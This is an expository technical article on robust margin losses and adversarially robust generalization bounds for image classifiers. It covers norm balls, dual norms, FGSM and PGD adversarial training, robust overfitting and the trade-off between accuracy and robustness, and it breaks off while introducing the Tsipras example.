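# The norm-ball requirement in robust margin losses and the generalization bounds built on it

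## What a robust margin loss requires

A robust margin loss measures how often a classifier fails when an adversary may alter its inputs slightly. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that have been changed too little for people to notice but that a trained classifier gets wrong, often with high confidence. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the effect in image classification. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not expose this weakness, because a classifier can be right on an image and wrong on a point very close to it. The robust margin loss therefore counts an input as correct only if the classifier gets every point within a fixed distance of it right, and by a set margin. Since 2018, researchers have tried to prove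 theorems that bound this loss on new data using its value on the training sample.

### Scores, margins and the standard loss

A classifier for K classes takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, and computes K scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the true class, the margin is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes:

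$$M(x,y) = f(x)_y - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)_j$$

The prediction is correct exactly when the margin is positive, so a tie counts as an error. If the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0 and the first class is the true one, the margin is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The −3.0 does not affect the margin because only the highest score among the other classes is subtracted.

The standard margin loss is the share of inputs whose margin is at most some threshold γ, where the pair (x, y) comes from the data distribution D:

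$$L_\gamma(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, M(x,y) \le \gamma \,\right]$$

The empirical version, written with a hat, is the same share computed on the n training examples. At γ = 0 the loss is the ordinary error rate. At a positive γ it also counts narrowly correct answers as errors. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the margin loss as a measure of how confidently the model predicts the correct label relative to the others. That is a fair first reading, though "confidence" here is a raw difference of scores with no fixed scale.

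### From a point to a ball

The robust version needs a neighbourhood. The norm ball around x is the set of all points x' whose distance from x, in a chosen norm, is at most ε:

$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms dominate this literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so its ball is round. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so its ball is a cube, and a point in it may differ from x by ε in every coordinate. A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete unless it states both the norm and the radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats both as part of the robustness specification and concedes that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ models human perception perfectly.

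The robust margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, and the robust margin loss is the share of inputs whose robust margin is at most γ:

$$RM(x,y) = \min_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} M(x',y)$$

$$R_\gamma(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, \exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : M(x',y) \le \gamma \,\right] = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, RM(x,y) \le \gamma \,\right]$$

The label y in these formulas is that of the ball's centre, so the definition assumes that every point in the ball has the same label. At γ = 0, the loss is the robust error.

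Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) write in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the loss requires "the whole norm ball around the original example to be labelled correctly". Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) repeat this almost unchanged in *S2O* and call it the crux of norm-based robustness. Strictly, the wording fits only γ = 0, because at a positive γ every point in the ball must be correct by a margin of more than γ.

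The robust margin loss is defined with the symbol ∃ ("there exists") because it counts failures. An input succeeds if every point in its ball has a margin above γ, so it fails if even one point has a margin of γ or less. The loss on one input is therefore 0 or 1, and it is 1 whether the bad region fills half the ball or only a sliver near the edge. Random noise is a much weaker test. If the classifier errs on a millionth of the ball's volume, a point drawn uniformly from the ball will almost never land there, but the robust margin loss on that input is still 1.

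The strictness suits the threat that Yin and colleagues describe, in which the adversary inspects the trained classifier and then chooses a point in the ball for each input. Such an adversary has no reason to choose at random. The worst point also depends on the classifier, so a small change in the weights may move it to another part of the ball. Proofs about ordinary error don't have to deal with this because their inputs don't change with the classifier.

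Since the ball around x contains x, the robust margin cannot exceed the margin at x. The robust margin loss is therefore at least the standard margin loss at every γ, and the robust error is at least the clean error. Zhao states the latter inequality beside his definition of robust risk. When ε is zero, the robust loss equals the standard loss.

### Two tolerances with different units

The radius ε and the threshold γ have different units, although both look like safety margins. The radius is a distance between inputs, measured in the units of the input coordinates, such as pixel intensities. The threshold is a difference between scores. Papers use different letters for these quantities. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), for instance, uses γ for the radius of the ball and ρ for the output margin.

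Multiplying the last layer of a network by ten multiplies every score and every margin by ten. No prediction changes, so the clean error and the robust error stay the same for every ε. But the robust margin loss at γ = 1 now equals the old loss at γ = 0.1, which may be much lower. A value of γ is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the network's weights. This is why the bounds for neural networks divide a measure of weight size by γ, and why Xiao and colleagues describe γ as normalizing the complexity of the network.

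A large margin at x ensures a large margin throughout the ball around x only if the margin cannot fall too quickly with distance. If it can fall by at most Λ per unit of distance, the robust margin is at least M(x, y) − Λε, so a standard margin above γ + Λε is enough to pass the robust test at γ. For a steep classifier, Λ is large and this condition is very demanding even when ε is small.

### One point, several balls

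For a linear classifier the robust margin has an exact formula, so a small case can be worked by hand. Take two classes, +1 and −1, and the function

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$$

which predicts +1 when it is positive. (To fit the definition above, give class +1 the score f(x) and class −1 the score 0.) At the point (1, 1), with true label +1, the margin is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The classifier is right.

Suppose an adversary can move the point by at most ε = 0.3. In the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging move is directly opposite the weight vector w = (3, 4), whose Euclidean length is 5. It takes the point to (0.82, 0.76) and lowers the margin by 0.3 · 5 = 1.5, leaving a robust margin of 0.5. In the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary can lower both coordinates by 0.3, which takes the point to (0.7, 0.7) and lowers the margin by 0.3 · (3 + 4) = 2.1. The robust margin is then −0.1, so the classifier is wrong at that corner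 of the square.

The multipliers 5 and 7 are two values of the dual norm. For any norm on the inputs, the dual norm of w is the largest change in w·v that a step v of length at most 1 can produce:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v$$

By Hölder's inequality, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights, because an adversary who can change every coordinate can use every weight to reduce the margin. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight. For a two-class linear classifier, the robust margin is the margin at x minus ε times the dual norm of w.

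| Set of allowed points, ε = 0.3 | Dual norm of w | Smallest margin | Passes at γ = 0 | Passes at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The point itself | – | 2 | yes | yes |
| ℓ1 ball | 4 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| ℓ2 ball | 5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| ℓ∞ ball | 7 | −0.1 | no | no |

Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the distance from the point to the decision boundary, which Zhao calls the local robust radius. Here it is 2/5 = 0.4 in the ℓ2 norm and 2/7, about 0.286, in the ℓ∞ norm. The radius 0.3 falls between these values, so the same point under the same classifier passes the ℓ2 test but fails the ℓ∞ test.

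The table also shows that a standard margin loss at a positive γ cannot substitute for the robust error. At γ = 1 the point passes the standard test, but the classifier makes an error inside the ℓ∞ ball. At γ = 3 the point fails the standard test, although the classifier is correct throughout the ℓ2 ball. Neither quantity bounds the other without some knowledge of how steep the function is.

With more than two classes, each rival class j has its own weight vector and so its own dual norm. For the ℓ∞ ball, the theorem of Yin and colleagues on multi-class linear classifiers rests on the comparison

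$$RM(x,y) = \min_{j \neq y} \left[ (w_y - w_j)\cdot x - \varepsilon\, \|w_y - w_j\|_1 \right]$$

A class that scores below the runner-up at x can overtake y within the ball even when the runner-up does not, if its weights differ more from those of y than the runner-up's do.

Nothing this simple exists for neural networks. Yin and colleagues point out that with even one hidden layer, finding the worst point means maximizing a non-concave function, which can be hard. In practice people run attacks, which search the ball but may miss a bad point, so an attack estimates the robust error from below.

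### The worst point depends on the loss

Theorists rarely work with the yes-or-no count directly. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the standard proof techniques want a function that changes gradually. Yin and colleagues use the ramp loss, which is 1 for any margin up to 0, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at γ:

$$\phi_\gamma(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & t \le 0 \\ 1 - t/\gamma & 0 < t < \gamma \\ 0 & t \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

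At every margin t, the loss lies between the error at margin 0, which is 1 when t ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the error at margin γ, which is 1 when t ≤ γ and 0 otherwise. Its steepest slope is 1/γ, which is why γ appears in the denominators of the bounds.

The ramp never rises as the margin grows. Its highest value in a ball therefore occurs where the margin is smallest, and

$$\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \phi_\gamma\big(M(x',y)\big) = \phi_\gamma\big(RM(x,y)\big)$$

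So the expected worst-case ramp loss lies between the robust error and the robust margin loss at γ. In the example above, with γ = 1, the ℓ2 ball has a robust margin of 0.5, which gives a worst-case ramp loss of 0.5. The robust error is 0 because the margin is above 0, and the robust margin loss is 1 because the margin is below γ.

Many papers instead define the robust margin loss using the point x* in the ball where some loss ℓ is highest, and count an error if the margin at x* is at most γ. Xiao and colleagues equate this loss-maximizer form with the "exists" form, and Jin and colleagues give only the loss-maximizer form. The two forms are equal when ℓ decreases as the margin increases, but they can differ for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, when there are three or more classes.

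Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the score differences:

$$\ell(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,f(x)_j - f(x)_y}\Big)$$

Suppose that a ball contains two points whose true class is the first of three. At the point with scores (0, −0.1, −0.1), the margin is 0.1, the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 1.03. At the point with scores (0, 0.1, −10), the margin is −0.1, the prediction is wrong and the cross-entropy is only 0.74. An adversary who picks whichever of the two has the higher cross-entropy takes the correctly classified point and reports no error. This happens because cross-entropy sums over all the rival classes, so two rivals close behind the true class can add up to more loss than one rival slightly ahead of it. The margin depends only on the strongest rival.

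The margin and the cross-entropy can disagree over a wider range as the number of classes K grows. For a given margin M, the cross-entropy is between log(1 + e^(−M)), when one rival is at that margin and the rest are far below, and log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−M)), when all K − 1 rivals are level. A cross-entropy below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction, and one above log K guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the prediction can be correct or wrong. With two classes there is no such range, and the two forms of the definition agree. With three classes the range is 0.69 to 1.10, and both score lists above fall inside it. The upper limit rises to 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand.

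*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point by comparing two outputs. The first is spread almost evenly over K classes with the true class slightly ahead, so the prediction is correct. The second is split almost evenly between the true class and one other class, which is slightly ahead, so the prediction is wrong. As K grows, the loss of the first output grows without limit, while the loss of the second stays near log 2.

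Robey and colleagues construct a linear classifier for which a correctly classified point has higher cross-entropy than a misclassified point in the same ball. Its three classes have scores −x2, −x1 and x1. The input is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the ball is an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8 around the input. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum, about 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. The margin is smallest at a point with scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), which is misclassified but has a cross-entropy of only about 0.92. Even an attack that maximized cross-entropy exactly would therefore miss the error, and the input would be counted as robust.

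They instead search directly for the smallest margin in the ball, one rival class at a time, and prove that this search is exact for any classifier. If the smallest margin is negative, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example, and if it is positive, the ball contains no adversarial example. Unlike the definition used here, theirs does not count an exact tie as an error. The proof assumes that the search finds the true minimum, which no one can guarantee for a deep network.

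Defining the robust margin loss through cross-entropy can make it too low but never too high. The point x* is in the ball, so an error there is always an error under the "exists" form, but the converse can fail. The main theorem of Xiao and colleagues is unaffected because their proof uses the smallest margin in the ball and so covers the "exists" form.

### What a generalization bound states

Anyone who trains a classifier can at best measure its loss on the training sample. A generalization bound limits how much worse the loss can be on the distribution the sample came from. The robust margin bound of Yin and colleagues is a good specimen. For a fixed γ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every classifier f in a given class satisfies

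$$R_0(f) \;\le\; \widehat{R}_\gamma(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the robust error on new data. The first term on the right is the robust margin loss on the training sample. The symbol 𝕽 stands for the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the worst-case losses of the class can fit random signs on the sample. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.018.

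The proof uses the ramp loss. The robust error is at most the expected worst-case ramp loss, which a standard theorem bounds by the average worst-case ramp loss on the sample plus the last two terms. That average is at most the robust margin loss on the sample. The bound holds for every f in the class at once, which is necessary because training picks f after looking at the data.

The radius ε appears on both sides of the inequality, since new inputs face the same adversary as training inputs. The threshold γ appears only on the training side, as Jin and colleagues stress for their own margin bounds. Choosing a larger γ in the analysis raises the training term, because more inputs fall short of it, and lowers the complexity term, because the ramp is less steep. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* describes the same trade-off for bounds on ordinary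 error, where the best case is a network with small weight norms and large margins. If the right side exceeds 1, the inequality is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

The robust generalization gap is the robust loss on the distribution minus the same loss on the training sample. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) both define it this way, and the 2022 paper also collects measured values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, adversarial training (training on the worst points an attack finds) gave a ResNet nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images and 47% on the test images. Yin and colleagues put the training figure at about 96%. Later methods reached about 80% in training and 60%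 in testing. All of these figures were measured with attacks, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

The gap fell from about 53 points to about 20, but test accuracy rose by only 13 points. The other 20 points of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training images, and the later classifiers still failed on about 40% of the test images.

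## From robust optimization to adversarial training

Robust optimization, which predates the study of adversarial examples, means choosing a solution for the worst data in a stated set instead of for the data at hand. For a classifier, that means picking weights that keep the loss low wherever an adversary moves the training inputs within the set. The choice of set matters a great deal, and a well-known exact result from before the deep learning era used one quite different from a norm ball around each point.

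### One budget for the whole sample

The result concerns the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier with f(x) = w·x + b and labels y = ±1. Training an SVM minimizes the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y f(x)}, plus a penalty on the size of w. The hinge loss is zero once the margin y f(x) reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. The usual justification for the penalty is that it limits the complexity of the classifier. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave it a different meaning. They let an adversary move the training inputs by δ₁, …, δₙ, with a total budget c for all the moves together. For any sample that no linear classifier separates perfectly, they proved that

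$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i + \delta_i)\} \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\}$$

The left side is the worst total loss the adversary can cause, and the right side is the SVM objective with a dual-norm penalty. The two are equal for every w and b, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

The proof uses the fact that moving one input by δ changes its margin by at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of w. The input's hinge loss therefore rises by at most that much, and the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget c on a single misclassified point, which exists because the data are not separable. That point's hinge loss is already positive, so it rises by the full decrease in margin.

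A norm ball around each input gives the adversary far more power, because it can move every input by ε at the same time. Xu and colleagues call sets of this kind "box-type" and object that they lead to overly conservative classifiers. For a linear classifier, the worst total hinge loss under separate balls is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\, 1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_* - y_i f(x_i)\}$$

Each example's hinge now contains the norm of w. If all n examples have margins below 1, the penalty adds up to nε‖w‖∗, which is n times the penalty under a shared budget of ε. An example with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖∗ adds nothing to the loss, whereas the shared-budget penalty applies whatever the margins are. The SVM theorem therefore doesn't carry over to the robust margin loss, although both involve the same dual norm.

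Xu and colleagues also used robustness to explain why SVMs do well on ordinary new data, by treating the test sample as a perturbed copy of the training sample. Their proof pairs test inputs with training inputs of the same label within distance c, and shows that the fraction paired tends to 1 as the sample grows. It does this by dividing the d-dimensional input space into cells of side c/√d. For images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and c = 1, that makes 28 cells along each axis and 28⁷⁸⁴ cells in all. The proof establishes the limit but gives no useful estimate for an image dataset of any feasible size.

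### The search for the closest error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples by looking for the smallest change that alters a network's prediction. Given an image x and a wrong class t, they posed the problem

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the network predicts } t \text{ at } x + r \text{ and } x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

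This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimizer, to minimize a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss ℓ(x + r, t) for the target class t, and adjusted the weight until the prediction changed to t.

The search succeeded on every sample for every network tested. One small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It misclassified none of the training images and 1.64% of the test images. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its training accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, produced only 5% errors. Some adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Images built to fool a network with 200 units per layer fooled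 the 100-unit network 20% of the time.

An exact solver, run for every wrong class, would find the ℓ2 distance from each input to its closest misclassified point. An input fails at radius ε when that distance is at most ε, so the distances would give the robust error at every radius. L-BFGS can overestimate them and so make a network look more robust than it is.

### One gradient step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples to the linear behavior of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Consider a linear score with weights w on d input coordinates. An ℓ∞ adversary who shifts each coordinate by ε, following the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmd when the average absolute weight is m. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε as d grows, but its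 effect on the score grows in proportion to d if m stays fixed. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

They suspected that networks are close enough to linear near an input for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weight vector. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x,y)\big)$$

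The attack needs one gradient computation and, unless some coordinate of the gradient is zero, it lands on a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, it finds the exact worst point. On a model that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. Training against the worst point then has a closed form:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\, \log\Big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\Big)$$

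Here the norm is inside the loss, as it was for the hinge loss with separate balls. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the norm's effect can fade once the model's predictions become confident enough, unlike the effect of an ordinary ℓ1 penalty.

For neural networks, where FGSM is only an approximation, they trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss at the FGSM point, recomputing that point as the weights changed. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. Training on random points in the ball evidently did little to reduce errors on the worst ones. But the 17.9% is the error against only the attack used in training, and a stronger attack might cause a much higher error.

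### Many steps and the min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the goal of training and only then chose an attack. They took over a min-max objective with a long history in robust optimization, which they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

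The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. FGSM makes a single attempt at the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever it leaves:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π maps a point to the nearest point of the ball. For the ℓ∞ ball, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in the ball. FGSM is a single step from x with α = ε.

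Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training inputs, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss at the points PGD found. By Danskin's theorem, if the functions are smooth, the gradient at an exact inner maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for deep networks, because common activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss on the training data fell steadily.

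*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tests how well PGD solves the inner maximization problem by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart from one another but with very similar losses. The paper therefore conjectures that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD, but it concedes that isolated higher maxima may exist.

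On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the results depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, so its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated that accuracy by at least ten points. FGSM is also unreliable for training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large radii, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD sometimes failed on small networks, which ended up predicting the same class for every image.

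Mądry and colleagues describe the objective as guaranteeing that no perturbation in the set can fool the network if the worst-case loss is small. This is right for the expectation over D, but training minimizes an average over n examples, and a low average on those examples does not guarantee a low loss on new ones.

### Robust overfitting

The drop that Yin and colleagues cite, from 96% robust accuracy on training data to 47% on test data, arose under PGD training on CIFAR-10. Clean test accuracy in such experiments was about 87%, so the network recognized new images reasonably well and failed mainly on the balls around them. On MNIST, the robust test error stayed close to the robust training error. A theory based only on the network and the radius would struggle to explain why the same objective and the same kind of attack gave a large gap on one dataset and a small one on the other.

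The gap also changes during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust test error from start to finish. It dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. The robust training loss kept falling throughout. In ordinary deep learning, longer training usually continues to help on test data. Rice and colleagues call the reversal robust overfitting, and they found it on four image datasets:

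| Dataset | Norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Error at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure at the end of training is unstable and varies by almost nine points across the last five epochs. The figures in the other rows vary by less than half a point, so their increases are not noise.

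An obvious remedy is to stop training early. When Rice and colleagues did so, plain PGD training reached 42.3% robust test error. The best published result for TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust error, was 43.4% with the same architecture and attack. TRADES also got worse when they trained it to the end. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 therefore came from stopping at a good time. Using test data to choose when to stop makes the error look lower than it is, but the effect here was small. With a smaller network and 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, they got 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best point in hindsight.

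Other standard remedies did no better. On the smaller network, cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, ended at a robust test error of 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 49.1%. The number of parameters doesn't explain the effect either. Wider networks also overfitted, but their best robust test error kept falling as width increased. Later explanations involve the norms of the weights or the stability of the training procedure. Even with early stopping, the robust error of 43% is more than three times the clean error of 12.7% that Mądry and colleagues measured.

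### Why robust accuracy can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether CIFAR-10 might simply be too small. They studied a case simple enough to solve. Pick a label y = ±1 at random, then draw the input from a Gaussian distribution centred at yμ:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g, \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

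Here μ is an unknown vector, g is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions and c is a small constant. With a single training example (x, y), the linear classifier with w = yx has at most 1% clean error with high probability. For robust accuracy in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, setting w to the average of yᵢxᵢ over n examples works if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. This sample size is nearly optimal, because if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is close to one half, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

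The √d comes from the noise variance σ², which is of order √d when σ is at its upper limit. The averaged weight vector equals μ plus an error of about σ/√n in each coordinate. These errors have random signs, so they largely cancel when the classifier scores a clean input. An ℓ∞ adversary can exploit all of them because it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the ℓ1 norm adds up absolute values. The errors contribute about 0.8εdσ/√n to this reduction, while the clean margin is about d. To keep the reduction below the clean margin, n must be of order ε²σ², which is ε²√d.

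For example, suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, σ = 5, and ε = 0.25. With one training example, the average margin on new inputs is about 10,000 and its standard deviation is about 2,550, so clean errors are very rare. But the ℓ1 norm of w is about 40,700, so the adversary can reduce the margin by about 10,200, and roughly half of all new inputs are misclassified under attack. With four examples, the ℓ1 norm falls to about 21,500, and the adversary can reduce the margin by only about 5,400. The standard deviation also falls to about 1,350, so robust errors become rare too.

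The theorem describes how the number of training examples needed grows with the input dimension. At a fixed radius, multiplying the dimension by 16 requires about four times as many examples for robustness, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. An increase from one example to four is small in absolute terms, and the theorem does not estimate how many more images CIFAR-10 would need for robustness.

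The lower bound follows from an attack that works against any classifier. The adversary computes the best estimate z of μ from the training sample and subtracts yz from every input. Given only the sample, inputs of both classes then have the same distribution. The shift stays within the ball when no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, which is the case when there are few samples. The adversary needs only one perturbation per class and doesn't have to inspect the classifier, so the bound holds even for a much weaker adversary than the one in the definition of robust error.

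Ordinary margin theory would not have revealed this separation. Schmidt and colleagues worked out the standard SVM margin bound for their Gaussian model and found that it requires a sample size that grows with d even for clean accuracy, even though one example is enough. Comparing a clean bound with a robust bound can therefore mislead if either is loose.

### When the data make robustness cheap

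They based their other model, the Bernoulli model, on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. Each coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example again suffices for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for robustness at radii of order τ, and no linear classifier is robust at radii above 3τ.

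A small nonlinearity removes the need for extra training data. Suppose the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 according to its sign. For any ε below 1, the adversary cannot change a sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. One training example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1%. This works even though the ball is much larger than the one that defeats linear classifiers, because the inputs lie far apart on a grid and the classifier rounds to that grid.

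The prediction held on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network sharply reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy, while the same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These experiments support the qualitative claim that robustness takes more data, and that how much more depends on the distribution, but they don't establish that real images behave like the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues say that image data may have less noise than their model, and that an algorithm with suitable prior knowledge could avoid the lower bound, which applies to methods that must work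 for most values of μ.

Unlabelled images could help if robust training is limited by a lack of data. In the Gaussian model, a classifier learned from one labelled example labels about 99% of new inputs correctly, which suggests that robust training lacks inputs, and that these can be labelled with little effort. Rice and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 images, ten times the size of the original training set, labelled by an ordinary classifier. With early stopping, the robust test error fell to 40.2%, from 46.7% for the same small network without the extra images. This was the only addition they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. Without early stopping, the error swung widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1%, so the extra data helped reliably only when they also chose the stopping point well.

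## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the label of nearby points

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and a learner can find it with a large enough sample. Some distributions have no such classifier. On those, the most accurate classifier differs from the most robust one, and more data does not remove the difference.

### When the best classifiers differ

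The Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label at each point separately, has the highest clean accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on all the predictions in the ball of radius ε around each input. If two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their balls share a point. The prediction at that point can't match both labels, so the classifier fails the robust test on at least one of the two inputs. If differently labelled inputs always lie more than 2ε apart, the balls of different classes never meet, and one classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy.

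*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Inputs are uniformly distributed on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of length ε with alternating labels, so ε = 0.1 gives ten strips. The Bayes classifier follows the strips and makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that predicts +1 everywhere has clean and robust errors of 50% each, and 50% is the lowest robust error possible here.

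They also split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_0(f) = \Pr\left[\, M(x,y) \le 0 \,\right] + \Pr\left[\, M(x,y) > 0 \ \text{and}\ RM(x,y) \le 0 \,\right]$$

The first part is the clean error. The second is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the strip example, the Bayes classifier has a clean error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%, while the constant classifier has a clean error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%.

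### One strong feature and many weak ones

Labels that flip every ε are an extreme case. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a distribution where the conflict is less obvious. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

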